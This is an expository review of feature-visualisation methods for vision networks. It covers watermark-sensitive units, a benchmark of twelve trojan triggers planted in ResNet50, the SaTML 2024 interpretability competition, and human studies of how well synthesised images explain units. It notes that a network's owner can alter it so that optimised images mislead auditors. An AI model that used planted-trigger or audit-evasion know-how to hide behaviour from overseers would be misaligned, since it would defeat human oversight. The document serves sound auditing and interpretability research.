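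In that later study, the researchers also removed watermark-sensitive units from DenseNet161, a larger relative of DenseNet121. They kept the network fixed and trained only a new output layer, on a different set of photographs, Caltech-256. Leaving out the 0.5 per cent of units most sensitive to Chinese characters, about 11 of 2,208, greatly reduced the new outputs' sensitivity to those characters. Leaving out up to 10 per cent had no significant effect on accuracy. The new outputs had evidently responded to watermarks through those few units, which is evidence of influence. However, the researchers chose the units using watermarked photographs, not synthetic distance.

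The outlier search also produced many false alarms. By the paper's main account, only one of the flagged units in ResNet18, four of 13 in MobileNetV2 and one of the first ten in DenseNet121 were character detectors. Of the six units flagged in CLIP's ResNet50, the strongest outlier detected white backgrounds, and the other five seemed to respond to rare but natural concepts, so the researchers could not call them undesirable. A researcher therefore still needs a test such as the watermarked copies to find out what a flagged unit detects.

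The search can also miss a spurious feature because it is too common. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that if many units respond to watermarks, those units no longer stand out. This is a realistic worry, since the study of 20 networks found that up to 285 of GoogLeNet's 1,000 class outputs were sensitive to Chinese characters. It also found class outputs that fell when characters were added. A search based on what activates a unit most would be unlikely to reveal these decreases, even though an output that falls with a watermark is also related to one that rises with it.

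### Twelve planted triggers

Bykov and colleagues recognised the watermarks only after seeing the optimised images, so we can't tell from their study how many other spurious features the method missed. Casper, Li and colleagues avoided this problem in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) by planting the features themselves. They retrained an ImageNet classifier, ResNet50, so that each of 12 triggers made it choose a class unrelated to the trigger. Security researchers call such planted associations trojans. For example, the retrained network classifies almost any photograph with a smiley emoji pasted onto it as a "bullfrog". Its accuracy on ordinary validation photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a normal test would give little sign of the triggers.

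Four triggers are patches, small pictures pasted onto a photograph. Four are styles, such as wood grain, that change the look of the whole image. The other four are objects that occur naturally in photographs, such as a fork, which makes the network label the photograph "cicada". The patches worked on 92 to 98 per cent of validation images, the styles on 82 to 100 per cent and the natural objects on 31 to 43 per cent.

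Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution tools, which mark the parts of an image that affected the network's answer. They gave these tools photographs that contained a patch trigger, and measured how well each tool's map correlated with the patch's true position. They compared the results with those of a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the network's output changes, consistently did better than the edge detector. Five other tools did modestly better on average, and the rest did not.

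They then tested nine methods without using any images that contained the triggers. One, TABOR, was designed to reconstruct small planted patches. Four optimise images as described earlier, either for the target class's output or for hidden units that raise it. Two of these use the Fourier method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, and the other two use a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position (a CPPN), which tends to give smoother images. The adversarial-patch method optimises a patch so that the network chooses the target class when the patch is pasted onto photographs. Two more methods do the same but create the patch with an image generator, either by adjusting the generator's internal activations or by retraining it.

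The ninth method, SNAFUE, combines optimised and natural images. It optimises several patches for the target class and records their activations in the network's last hidden layer. It then searches about 265,000 patches of natural images for those with the most similar activations, and keeps the ten that best change the network's answer.

For each trigger, 100 people saw ten images from one method and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. A separate group saw the images from all nine methods. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with averages for each type of trigger calculated from the results for individual triggers.

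| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Fourier, hidden units | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Fourier, class output | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| CPPN, hidden units | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| CPPN, class output | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Generator, adjusted | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Generator, retrained | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
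| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

### Reading the success rates

The Fourier method, which Bykov and colleagues use for their synthetic distances, gave people no useful information about the triggers. CPPN images for the same class outputs raised the success rate from 12 to 37 per cent, so not all optimised images fail in this way.

One reason for the difficulty is that the "bullfrog" output still responds to bullfrogs, so an optimised image can activate it strongly by showing frogs, without any trace of the emoji. SNAFUE avoids this by rejecting patches that the network would place near the target class. A synthetic distance has no such safeguard, so it could miss a trigger shared by two outputs. But the distance depends on the network's responses, which a faint trace of the trigger might affect even if people can't see it. Casper and colleagues did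 not measure this.

Images optimised for hidden units did no better than those optimised for class outputs, and with the CPPN method they did worse. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network may represent a trigger by a pattern over many units, so that images for single units mostly show irrelevant features. The way they chose the units may also have contributed. They doubled each hidden unit's activation on validation photographs and selected the ten units that raised the target output the most. If a unit has activation h and a weight w to the target output, doubling h adds w × h to that output. A unit that is active only when the trigger is present would have a mean activation of about zero on photographs without it, so doubling its activation would add almost nothing, even if its weight were large. It would rank below a unit with a small weight that is active on most photographs.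 For patch triggers, the selection is therefore limited by what the photographs contain, which is the problem that optimised images were meant to avoid.

SNAFUE's results also depend partly on which images its collection contains. It did far better with natural objects (77 per cent) than with patches (29 per cent), and real photographs contain plenty of apples and sandwiches but few copies of a particular green star. SNAFUE can also miss a trigger that is in the collection. When Casper and colleagues added the actual patch triggers, it put the right one among its top ten images in only two of four cases.

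The success rates are imprecise, despite the large number of participants, because results differ greatly between the 12 triggers. For the fork, 98 per cent of people answered correctly with images from the adjusted generator, but only 1 per cent did with images from the retrained generator. With 100 people per question, the standard error for a single trigger is at most 5 percentage points. If we treat the 12 triggers as a sample of possible triggers, however, the standard error of the adjusted generator's average of 47 per cent is about 11 points. The ranking of the best few methods could easily change with a new set of triggers.

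Multiple choice can also make a failed method look successful. TABOR's images looked essentially like random noise, yet 45 per cent of people chose the correct answer for the jellybean style. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise looked more like jellybeans than like the other options. Comparisons between types of trigger also need care, because the options were pictures for patches and styles but words for natural objects.

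Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis methods achieve more than attribution tools with less data. That is plausible, but they scored attribution by the position of a patch and synthesis by people's answers, so the scores are not directly comparable. Photographs can also be used without attribution tools. Someone who had pictures of emoji-covered objects could look at the labels the network gave them and notice how many were "bullfrog". The researchers say that, where such pictures exist, direct analysis may be as good as an interpretability tool, or better.

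### Triggers that need a particular class

The benchmark tests links from an input to an output, not links between units. It did not require anyone to determine which hidden units detect the emoji or whether those units respond alike.

Four triggers come closer to a relation between features because they work only in images of one class. A green star makes the network answer "orangutan" in an image of a wallet, and a strawberry makes it answer "goose" in an image of a red wolf. Training taught the network not to react to these triggers in images of other classes. The network must therefore combine evidence of the star with evidence of the wallet to give the planted answer, so the star's influence on the "orangutan" output depends on another feature.

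Averaged over the nine methods, people recognised the two patches that work on any image 43 per cent of the time and the two that work only on images of a particular class 24 per cent of the time. This difference may be due to the pictures chosen for the patches, since each group had only two patches and some methods did better with the class-specific ones.

Even a perfect score would not have shown that a method can discover the combination of class and trigger. For class-specific triggers, the researchers supplied the correct class, so the methods that place a patch on a photograph used photographs of that class. Survey participants were asked only about the trigger. A stricter test would withhold the class and require both the star and the wallet to be identified.

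### The 2024 competition and later benchmarks

A competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, invited entrants to beat the 49 per cent achieved by all nine methods together. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four new methods. Jieun Yun's team set a new record by retraining an image generator in a modified way. FEUD, ranked second on MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page, optimises a patch, describes it in words with CLIP and then uses a diffusion model to make the patch more realistic.

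The fourth-placed entry, Prototype Generation, was the closest to ordinary activation maximisation. It optimises pixels directly with only weak restrictions. Its creators, Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, first maximised the class output and found that the stronger features of the normal class tended to hide the triggers. They changed the objective and added a diversity term, but the triggers still tended to be hidden.

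The benchmark may put weakly restricted methods at a disadvantage. The organisers planted triggers that people can easily recognise, and they predicted in *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* that strongly regularised images would therefore do well. An image generator that produces recognisable objects suits such triggers, but it might do badly with a spurious feature that has no familiar shape, such as a compression artefact.

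The competition also asked entrants to name four further triggers in the network, which the organisers kept secret. Entrants could use any method but had no list of options. The triggers were all natural objects: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Yun's team and Angus Nicolson identified all four. FEUD and Prototype Generation each led to three correct answers, and an entry using SNAFUE identified one trigger.

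The entrant using SNAFUE wrongly guessed a barrel for the trigger that leads to "drum" and boxing gloves for the one that leads to "punching bag". A barrel resembles a drum, and boxing gloves go with a punching bag, so the search through natural patches had apparently found features of the target class instead of the planted trigger.

Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, learns a linear map from CLIP's representations to the hidden activations of the network under study, which turns any word into a direction in a hidden layer. It needs neither photographs of the trigger nor optimised images. The dot product of that direction with the gradient of a class output measures how sensitive the class is to the word. This is a relation between a direction and an output, and it concerns influence, not co-activation. The method's coverage depends on the list of words, which Nicolson obtained by asking a language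 model for terms similar to each ImageNet class.

Both entries that found all four secret triggers compared the altered network with a clean one. Nicolson looked for words that only the altered network was sensitive to, and Yun's team looked for differences in the two networks' predictions. Comparing the networks rules out most of the normal features of a class. But a network that learned a spurious feature in its original training, such as ImageNet's watermarks, usually has no clean version to compare it with. Success in the competition may therefore overstate how well these methods would work on such features.

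Across the 2023 study and the competition, at least one method helped people find each patch and natural object, but none reliably helped with styles. Casper and colleagues say either current techniques can't represent styles well or people can't recognise styles from the resulting images. The benchmark has remained in use, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives FEUD's results on it.

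*SwordBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, also uses watermarks. It includes a dataset of ten ImageNet classes, each paired with a watermark that appears on the training images so that a model comes to rely on it. The test compares accuracy on clean and watermarked versions of the same photographs. The benchmark is designed to evaluate methods that steer a model by changing its internal representation of an image, so it doesn't score measures of relatedness.

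Giving two unrelated classes the same watermark in this design would provide the missing test. Their outputs would then have a known relation, like the one suspected between the broom and the safe. One could compute the natural distance between them on clean photographs and on watermarked ones, and compare both with the synthetic distance. Clean photographs should show little or no relation, and watermarked photographs should show a strong one. If the synthetic distance also showed a strong relation, optimised images would have revealed a relation that clean photographs miss because they lack the watermark.

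## Whether optimised images are processed like natural ones

An optimised image and a photograph can both activate a unit strongly while exciting different units in earlier layers. Suppose a cat unit adds up the activations of three earlier units, for fur, ears and whiskers. A photograph of a cat might produce activations of 4, 3 and 3, totalling 10, while an optimised image covered in fur might produce 100, 0 and 0. A second unit that adds up only ears and whiskers would respond to the photograph with 6 and to the optimised image with 0. The two units would be active together on photographs of cats, but the cat unit's optimised image would show no relation between them. A third unit that reads only fur would respond to that image as strongly as the cat unit, although fur supplies only 4 of the cat unit's total of 10 on the photograph.

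A cross-response describes a network's ordinary behaviour only if the optimised image excites roughly the same earlier units as photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues proved theorems about what a maximum can guarantee, and they also tested this condition experimentally.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

They tested the class outputs of InceptionV1, because for these it is clear which photographs an optimised image should resemble. They picked ten classes at random, made ten optimised images for each with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, and discarded photographs that the network misclassified. For each pair of images, they computed the Spearman correlation between all the activations in a layer, position by position. They estimated that a full comparison across all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years, so they also sampled the pairs.

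Let s_same be the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, s_diff the average between photographs of different classes, and s_opt the average between a photograph and an optimised image for its class. The score for a layer is

(s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

The score is 1 if the optimised image resembles the class's photographs as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. With invented values of 0.30 for s_same, 0.10 for s_diff and 0.12 for s_opt, the score would be 0.1.

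The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Cosine similarity and the Pearson correlation led to the same conclusion. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimised image may differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges. But the low scores extended into the middle layers, where the researchers would expect an image that explains ordinary processing to resemble photographs. They conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes natural ones.

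The test measures whether an optimised image excites the units that its class usually excites. A score of 0 means that the optimised cat image resembles photographs of cats about as much as a photograph of a pizza does. It doesn't mean that the activations are abnormal, since the network processes pizza photographs normally. The test is the right one for studying relations, because we can't learn from an image that fails it which early units normally accompany the cat output.

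The calculation may exaggerate the difference. Comparing activations position by position makes the score depend on layout, and photographs often have their subject in the centre, while optimised images tend to repeat a pattern across the frame. Averaging each channel over all positions first would show how much of the difference is due to layout. The score is also unstable when s_same and s_diff are close. If they were 0.12 and 0.10, an error of 0.01 in s_opt would change the score by 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where the gap was below 0.01 and smoothed the curve over neighbouring layers, which reduces but does not eliminate the instability.

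The rise in the last third is partly due to the network's structure. A class output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so no image can raise it far without activating some of the units that have positive weights for that class. The experiment also covers only one network, from 2014, and one way of making images, from 2017.

An optimised image would have to pass this test to be trusted as a guide to ordinary processing, but passing wouldn't be enough. Geirhos and colleagues compare the test to an X-ray, which can reveal a fracture but can't rule out a problem that only a blood test would find. The test can miss differences partly because a correlation over a whole layer mostly reflects the majority of its units. Suppose an output depends on watermarks through five channels out of a thousand. An optimised image could match photographs on the other 995 and score well,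 even if those five behaved very differently. The model metamers of Feather and colleagues are another reason for caution, because people often can't recognise them even though their late-layer activations match a photograph's.

### How far the activations exceed the natural range

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* reports that optimised images for 45 channels of InceptionV1 produced ten times the activation of photographs that already activated those channels strongly. The photographs came from the top of each channel's activation range over 50,000 images. Stopping the optimisation early did not make the optimised images look natural, so the size of the activation is only part of the difference between them and photographs.

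If optimised images raised all units' activations by the same factor, the measured relations between units would not change. For example, if photographs gave activations of 10 in the husky unit and 8 in the malamute unit, and the husky unit's optimised images gave 100 and 80, the malamute unit would still respond at 0.8 of the husky unit's level. The relation would change if the activations rose by different factors. If the malamute unit's activation rose only threefold, to 24, the fraction would fall to 0.24. A large activation is therefore a reason to check the relation at natural activation levels, but it does not prove the relation wrong.

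*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* examines a model that predicts brain responses. A grey image optimised for a face-selective area raised the predicted response to 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a portrait photograph and about −0.02 for random noise. The comparison uses only one photograph, and the responses are the model's predictions, not brain measurements. According to the paper, the model need not be treating the image as a face in any everyday sense. A colour version had fine texture over the face that the grey version lacked but reached 0.343, so visibly different images can produce nearly the same predicted response.

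Even so, the cross-responses in this study broadly agree with what neuroscientists know about these areas. The image for the face area lowered the place area's predicted response to −0.147, and the image for the place area lowered the face area's to −0.125. The early visual areas V1, V2 and V3, which have overlapping preferences, responded to one another's images, even though the objective discouraged shared responses by subtracting the average response of the rest of the cortex. Images that drive a model beyond its responses to photographs can thus still reveal real relations. They can also obscure those relations, as when the image for V3 produced a higher predicted response in the neighbouring area V4 (0.251) than in V3 itself (0.179).

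### Starting from a photograph

One way to keep an optimised image closer to natural processing is to start from a photograph instead of noise. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) does this and adds a penalty for moving away from the photograph inside the network. If x₀ is the photograph and h(x) is the list of activations that an image x produces in a chosen layer, the method maximises

a(x) − λ · |h(x) − h(x₀)|,

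where a(x) is the unit's activation and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An early layer works best for h. A penalty on the pixels themselves allows only faint changes, and a penalty in a very late layer lets unnatural shapes appear.

The study then repeated the path test of Geirhos and colleagues, using the Pearson correlation. Conventional optimised images failed again. On average, the accentuated images followed the paths of their class's photographs more closely than those photographs followed one another's. The penalty accounts for part of this success, because it rewards closeness to a photograph in an early layer, where conventional images do badly. Intermediate values of λ, the penalty's strength, gave the best results, because the images drifted towards conventional ones with λ at 0 and hardly differed from the photograph with a high λ.

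A synthesised image can be closer to photographs than the photographs are to one another. Suppose that each photograph's activations are the sum of a part common to its class and an individual part, and that two photographs of the same class correlate at 0.36. An image with only the common part would correlate with each of them at √0.36, or 0.6. A score above 1 in the path test may therefore mean that an image is unusually typical of its class, which does not make it a more accurate guide to what a single unit responds to.

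Researchers could also use accentuation to measure relations between features in images close to ordinary ones. They could start from a photograph of a dog, raise the husky unit's activation slightly, and record how much the malamute unit's activation changes. This would show the effect of strengthening the husky feature, but it would not show that the feature was already present in the photograph. When *Feature Accentuation* accentuated the "school bus" output on a picture of an iguana, the picture changed considerably, even though the network had detected nothing like a school bus in it.

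### Matching the distribution of activations

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces the usual objective of maximising a unit's activation. It adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images. For a class output, the references are 50 random photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

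The matching works on one channel at a time. The researchers sort the channel's activations over all positions in each reference image and average the sorted lists, which gives a typical lowest value, second-lowest value and so on. They then sort the synthesised image's activations and pull each one towards the reference value of the same rank. For example, if a channel has activations of 5, 0, 9 and 1 at four positions and the sorted reference values are 0, 0, 1 and 6, the targets are 1, 0, 6 and 0, and the mean squared error is (16 + 0 + 9 + 1)/4 = 6.5. Gradient steps on the pixels reduce this error, summed over channels and layers. A pattern repeated across the whole frame gives too many high values, so the objective penalises it.

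Görgün and colleagues compared their images with images from three other methods. One, DeepInversion, also uses statistics of natural activations, but it optimises the class score as well. The table gives results for the class outputs of ResNet50. The CLIP column shows how often CLIP, a separate model, recognised the intended class. FID measures the distance between the activations of synthesised images and photographs in ResNet50's last hidden layer, so a lower value is better.

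| Images | ResNet50 chooses the intended class | CLIP chooses the intended class | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | – | 69.1% | – |
| Fourier method (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert) | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| Fixed frequency strengths (Fel and colleagues) | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |

CLIP's result is the most informative because VITAL does not use CLIP to make the images, whereas the researchers acknowledge that FID is aligned with their objective. The advantage also held on a vision transformer, ViT-L/16, where CLIP recognised 68.2 per cent of VITAL's images and 1.7 per cent of those from the Fourier method. Participants in a 58-person study also found VITAL's images easier to understand. The main evaluation shows that the images are recognisable and have natural activation statistics, but it does not show directly that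 they follow natural paths, because it does not include the path test.

The older methods' low scores matter for studying relations between features. ResNet50 classifies only 21 per cent of the Fourier images as the intended class, so on the other 79 per cent another output responds more strongly than the intended one. Some of these responses reflect real likeness and others probably do not. For an image of "Maltese dog" made with Fel and colleagues' method, the network gave a probability of 0.41 to "silky terrier", another small dog, and 0.20 to "coral reef". However, Görgün and colleagues ran the Fourier method with the random crops and noise recommended for Fel and colleagues' method, so the Fourier method might do better with its original settings.

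The same caution applies to their test of 90 hidden units in ResNet50. They measured how often a synthesised image activated a unit more than one of the unit's 50 most activating photographs did. This happened in 56 per cent of comparisons for VITAL, 31 per cent for the Fourier method and 26 per cent for the method of Fel and colleagues. The older methods' images therefore usually activated a unit less than its top photographs did, which is hard to reconcile with activations ten times higher. Geirhos and colleagues did observe much larger activations for optimised images in a ResNet50, so the difference probably comes more from the settings than from the network. A study that uses optimised images to measure relations should report their activations next to those of photographs, because the tenfold difference may not hold.

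### What closeness to photographs costs

VITAL reproduces natural relations well. ResNet50 gave "tiger" a probability of 0.863 and "tiger cat" 0.136 on photographs of tigers, and 0.861 and 0.138 on VITAL's image. On DeepInversion's image, the probabilities were 0.998 and 0.001, which would hide the relation between the two classes.

But this agreement follows almost directly from the objective. Matching a channel's distribution also matches its average. ResNet50 computes its class outputs as weighted sums of the channel averages in its last block, which is one of the blocks that VITAL matches. If the match were exact, every class output would respond to the tiger image with its average response to the 50 reference photographs of tigers. The synthetic cross-response would then equal a natural one, which a researcher could get by running the 50 photographs through the network.

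The image would also omit features that are missing from the photographs. If none of the reference photographs of brooms contained a watermark, the matched activations would include no sign of one, even if the "broom" output responds strongly to watermarks. For class outputs, the basic objective does not include the output. The class affects the objective only through the choice of photographs, so the image shows how the network represents such photographs, not which parts of them raise the output.

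Görgün and colleagues partly address this for hidden units by weighting each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributes to the chosen unit. For example, channels that respond to grass may be active in most photographs of birds without contributing to a beak detector, and the weighting reduces their effect. When the researchers applied it to the output for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image kept the cap and lost most of the rest. They describe this as a trade-off between an image that people easily understand and one that is faithful to the network's reasoning. The weighting still can't add a feature that no reference image contains.

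Matching by rank also ignores position and treats each channel separately. It controls how often an "ear" channel and an "eye" channel are active, but not whether the ears sit above the eyes. The researchers report that this can lose local details, and their examples of unrealistic structure include a husky. Matching by rank therefore only weakly constrains relations that depend on how features are arranged, even when every channel's distribution looks natural.

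Some other recent methods keep images close to photographs by restricting the search to text prompts, from which a diffusion model generates the image. Zhou and colleagues point out that information is lost when an image passes through a prompt. They consider the loss mild for class outputs, whose labels can usually be put into words, so it should matter more for hidden units whose features have no name. Their method, EnergyDPS, aims to avoid this loss.

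### When an unusual path does not matter

The path test does not refute every relation found with optimised images. The husky and malamute outputs depend only on the activations of the last hidden layer. If an optimised image produces a natural pattern there, the cross-response is a fair measure of how the outputs are related, even if the activations in earlier layers were unnatural. This is consistent with Bykov and colleagues' finding that natural and synthetic distances agree closely for ResNet18's outputs. But a claim about which early or middle units are active along with the husky output does depend on the path, so the results of Geirhos and colleagues are a serious objection to it.

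The late layers still need checking. Görgün and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the last hidden layer for five dog breeds. Photographs formed five clusters, but the Fourier images for all five breeds landed at one point, away from every cluster. Maps of this kind can distort distances, so the gap may look larger than it is. But if the activations were nearly identical, each output would respond almost equally to all five images, and the cross-responses could not show which breeds are most alike.

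Someone auditing a network may be looking for an unusual path. In the network that Casper and colleagues altered, a smiley emoji made the "bullfrog" output respond. An optimised image that showed the emoji would probably score badly on the path test, since emojis and frogs excite different units, but it would reveal a real link that photographs of frogs could not. An image closely matched to photographs of frogs would pass the test but would not show the emoji. Prototype Generation uses weak restrictions to aim for natural paths without matching photographs so closely. However, its creators write in *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) that capturing triggers reliably would probably take larger batches and careful tuning of the diversity term when a class has many natural features.

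An auditor can't rely on an unusual optimised image alone, because it may be a quirk of the optimisation with no effect on any input the network will meet. Geirhos and colleagues also warn that someone who controls a network can deliberately alter it so that optimised images mislead while its accuracy barely changes, and that evidence from natural images can be manipulated too. They conclude that optimised images are not a reliable audit tool for an outside party that did not train the network. For ordinary research, they recommend using the images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside photographs. For example, if an image suggests a link between emojis and bullfrogs, the auditor can test this by adding emojis to ordinary photographs and recording how often the network's answer changes.

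## What people can predict from each kind of image

Most claims about a relation between features involve a person looking at images. Bykov and colleagues could compute that the zebra and lionfish outputs were close, but they had to look at the photographs to attribute this to stripes, and they labelled the clusters of CLIP channels by eye. If a unit's images mislead people about what it responds to, they will name the relation wrongly even when the computed distance is accurate. One test of the images is to ask people to predict how the unit will respond to a new picture. This is stricter than asking whether the images make sense, because people can find a set of images coherent and still be wrong about the unit.

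### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the first such test on hidden units, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. For one channel of InceptionV1, a participant saw nine reference images that excited the channel strongly and nine that it responded to least. These were either photographs or images optimised with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. The participant had to pick which of two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range on ImageNet, excited the channel more.

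Ten people who knew convolutional networks judged 45 channels. The researchers drew 36 at random from nine layers and chose the other nine because they looked easy to interpret. Participants were right 92 ± 2 per cent of the time with photographs and 82 ± 4 per cent with optimised images (margins are two standard errors). Without reference images, they were close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Optimised images therefore helped participants considerably, but led to more than twice as many errors as photographs. When participants answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster and more confident with photographs.

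A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, varied the number and type of reference images. Given a single strongly activating image, people were right 73 per cent of the time with a photograph and 65 per cent with an optimised image. Given nine images from each extreme of activation, they were right 91 per cent of the time with photographs and 72 per cent with optimised images. Experts did no better than laypeople. In the first experiment, accuracy was only slightly, and not significantly, higher on the hand-picked channels than on the random ones. This counts against the suspicion that published examples make optimised images look much more informative than they usually are.

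One objection is that the test pictures were also photographs, which favours photographs as references. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to show how units behave on natural inputs. They add that advocates of optimised images see an advantage in not having to make them look like photographs, because this should isolate what a unit responds to.

That reply is convincing for predicting activations on more photographs, but less so for identifying relations between features. A participant who mistakes the snow in photographs of huskies for the husky unit's feature will probably still pick the next strongly activating photograph correctly, because it is likely to contain snow too. But they would wrongly conclude that the husky unit shares a feature with a snow detector.

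### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that more directly tests the claim that optimisation isolates causes. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. In one copy, the square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Because both copies came from the same photograph, participants needed to know which part of the picture activates the unit, not just that it responds to snowy pictures, for example.

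The experiment used 18 units of InceptionV1, one from each of two branches in nine layers. Different groups of 50 crowd workers saw different reference images:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Optimised images | 68 ± 4% |
| Photographs, photographs mixed with optimised images, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60 ± 3% |

People did better than chance without reference images because the photograph itself contains clues. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have been right about 63 per cent of the time, as would always choosing the copy whose covered area had varied less in colour and brightness. Adding reference images of any kind helped only a little. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so inattention doesn't explain the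 low accuracy.

The results don't support the claim that optimised images give people a better grasp of causes, but they don't rule out a small advantage, because each score has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points and the difference between two scores has a margin of about 5. The intervention was also coarse, since each square covered 16 per cent of the picture if the photographs were 224 pixels square, as in the earlier experiment. A square that size could hide a dog's eyes and most of its face together, and then knowing that the unit responds to eyes alone wouldn't help.

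Photographs led by 10 points in the earlier task but had no lead in the occlusion task. We would expect this if part of their advantage came from backgrounds and other correlated details, which help people match whole photographs but not compare two copies of the same one. But the occlusion task was also much harder, and a hard task shrinks the differences between conditions.

In an experiment reported in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), 174 people did the occlusion task with class outputs. They were significantly more likely to answer correctly with images made by the method of Fel and colleagues than with images made by the 2017 method. The 2021 result may therefore understate how useful current optimised images are. But an improvement over an older optimisation method does not show that the new images are more useful than photographs, and the experiment used class outputs, which are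 easier to name than hidden units.

### Nine models and less extreme photographs

Researchers developed the 2017 method largely on InceptionV1. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task on nine models, including ConvNeXt, vision transformers and CLIP. They collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units and adjusted the optimisation for each model so that the images activated its units comparably.

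People were around 80 per cent accurate for all nine models when they had photographs as references, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Photographs also helped people more than optimised images did in every model tested with both. The researchers made no optimised images for the transformers because they did not consider the available method well justified. Optimised images were more helpful for a ResNet50 trained against adversarial examples than for the ordinary ResNet50, but photographs were still far more helpful for the adversarially trained model.

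For most models, the units that people understood well from photographs were not reliably the ones they understood well from optimised images. If a researcher names both units in a pair from the same kind of image, one may therefore be much harder to interpret than the other.

The most important result for relations comes from a harder version of the task, in which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used less extreme test photographs for ResNet50 and CLIP's ResNet50. Earlier tests had used the most and least activating photographs in ImageNet. When the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell almost to chance with optimised images, even though such a photograph activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the others. People thus recognise the very top of a unit's range, and the name they give a relation may describe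 only what happens there.

The less extreme photographs may activate the unit through a different feature, which people could not learn about from the references. The researchers found that activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate peak at the top, and took this as a sign that the feature stays the same. This is weak evidence, because a unit that responds to both cats and cars could also have a smooth distribution.

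### How much of the task is matching pictures

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the task. They replaced the participant with DreamSim, a model that estimates how alike two images look to people. For each test photograph q, they compute a margin m(q), its average similarity to the strongly activating references minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If q⁺ is the photograph that excites the unit more and q⁻ is the other, the probability of a correct choice is

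p = σ(α · (m(q⁺) − m(q⁻))),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. If q⁺ has similarities of 0.60 and 0.30, its margin is 0.30. If q⁻ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.40, its margin is −0.05. The difference is positive, so p is above one half. The score for a unit is the average of p over 20 such pairs.

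Across the units that people had judged, this score correlated with human accuracy at 0.80. The human accuracy figures are noisy because they rest on about 30 answers per unit, and the researchers estimate that even a perfect measure would reach a correlation of only about 0.82. They also used the score to pick units that nobody had tested, and 236 new participants found the high-scoring units easier than the low-scoring ones. Across 835 models, those that classify ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores.

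DreamSim has no information about a unit except which images excite it, yet its comparisons predict human success well. This suggests that people succeed mostly when the test photograph looks like the references. They may still be recognising the unit's feature, because a shared feature makes pictures look alike. But visual similarity offers a simple explanation for why people do better with photographs than with optimised images, which rarely look like any photograph even when they show the right feature.

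Poor human scores are therefore not evidence against cross-responses, which do not depend on anyone recognising what an optimised image shows.

People can also solve the two-photograph task by elimination, rejecting the photograph that looks like the weakly activating references without knowing what the unit detects. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about its feature. Participants were still right 60.0 per cent of the time for a ResNet50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer.

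Elimination cannot explain the whole advantage of photographs. When Borowski and colleagues showed one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, photographs still led by about 8 points. The lead was 19 points with nine images from each extreme. Elimination may explain part of that increase, since photographs that barely activate a unit are probably easier to compare with a test photograph than images optimised to lower its activation.

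### Features from sparse autoencoders

The automated score showed no systematic difference between a model's original units and features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder, although Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel describe this as a first exploratory analysis. Newer experiments with people use sparse autoencoder features, and participants no longer choose between two photographs.

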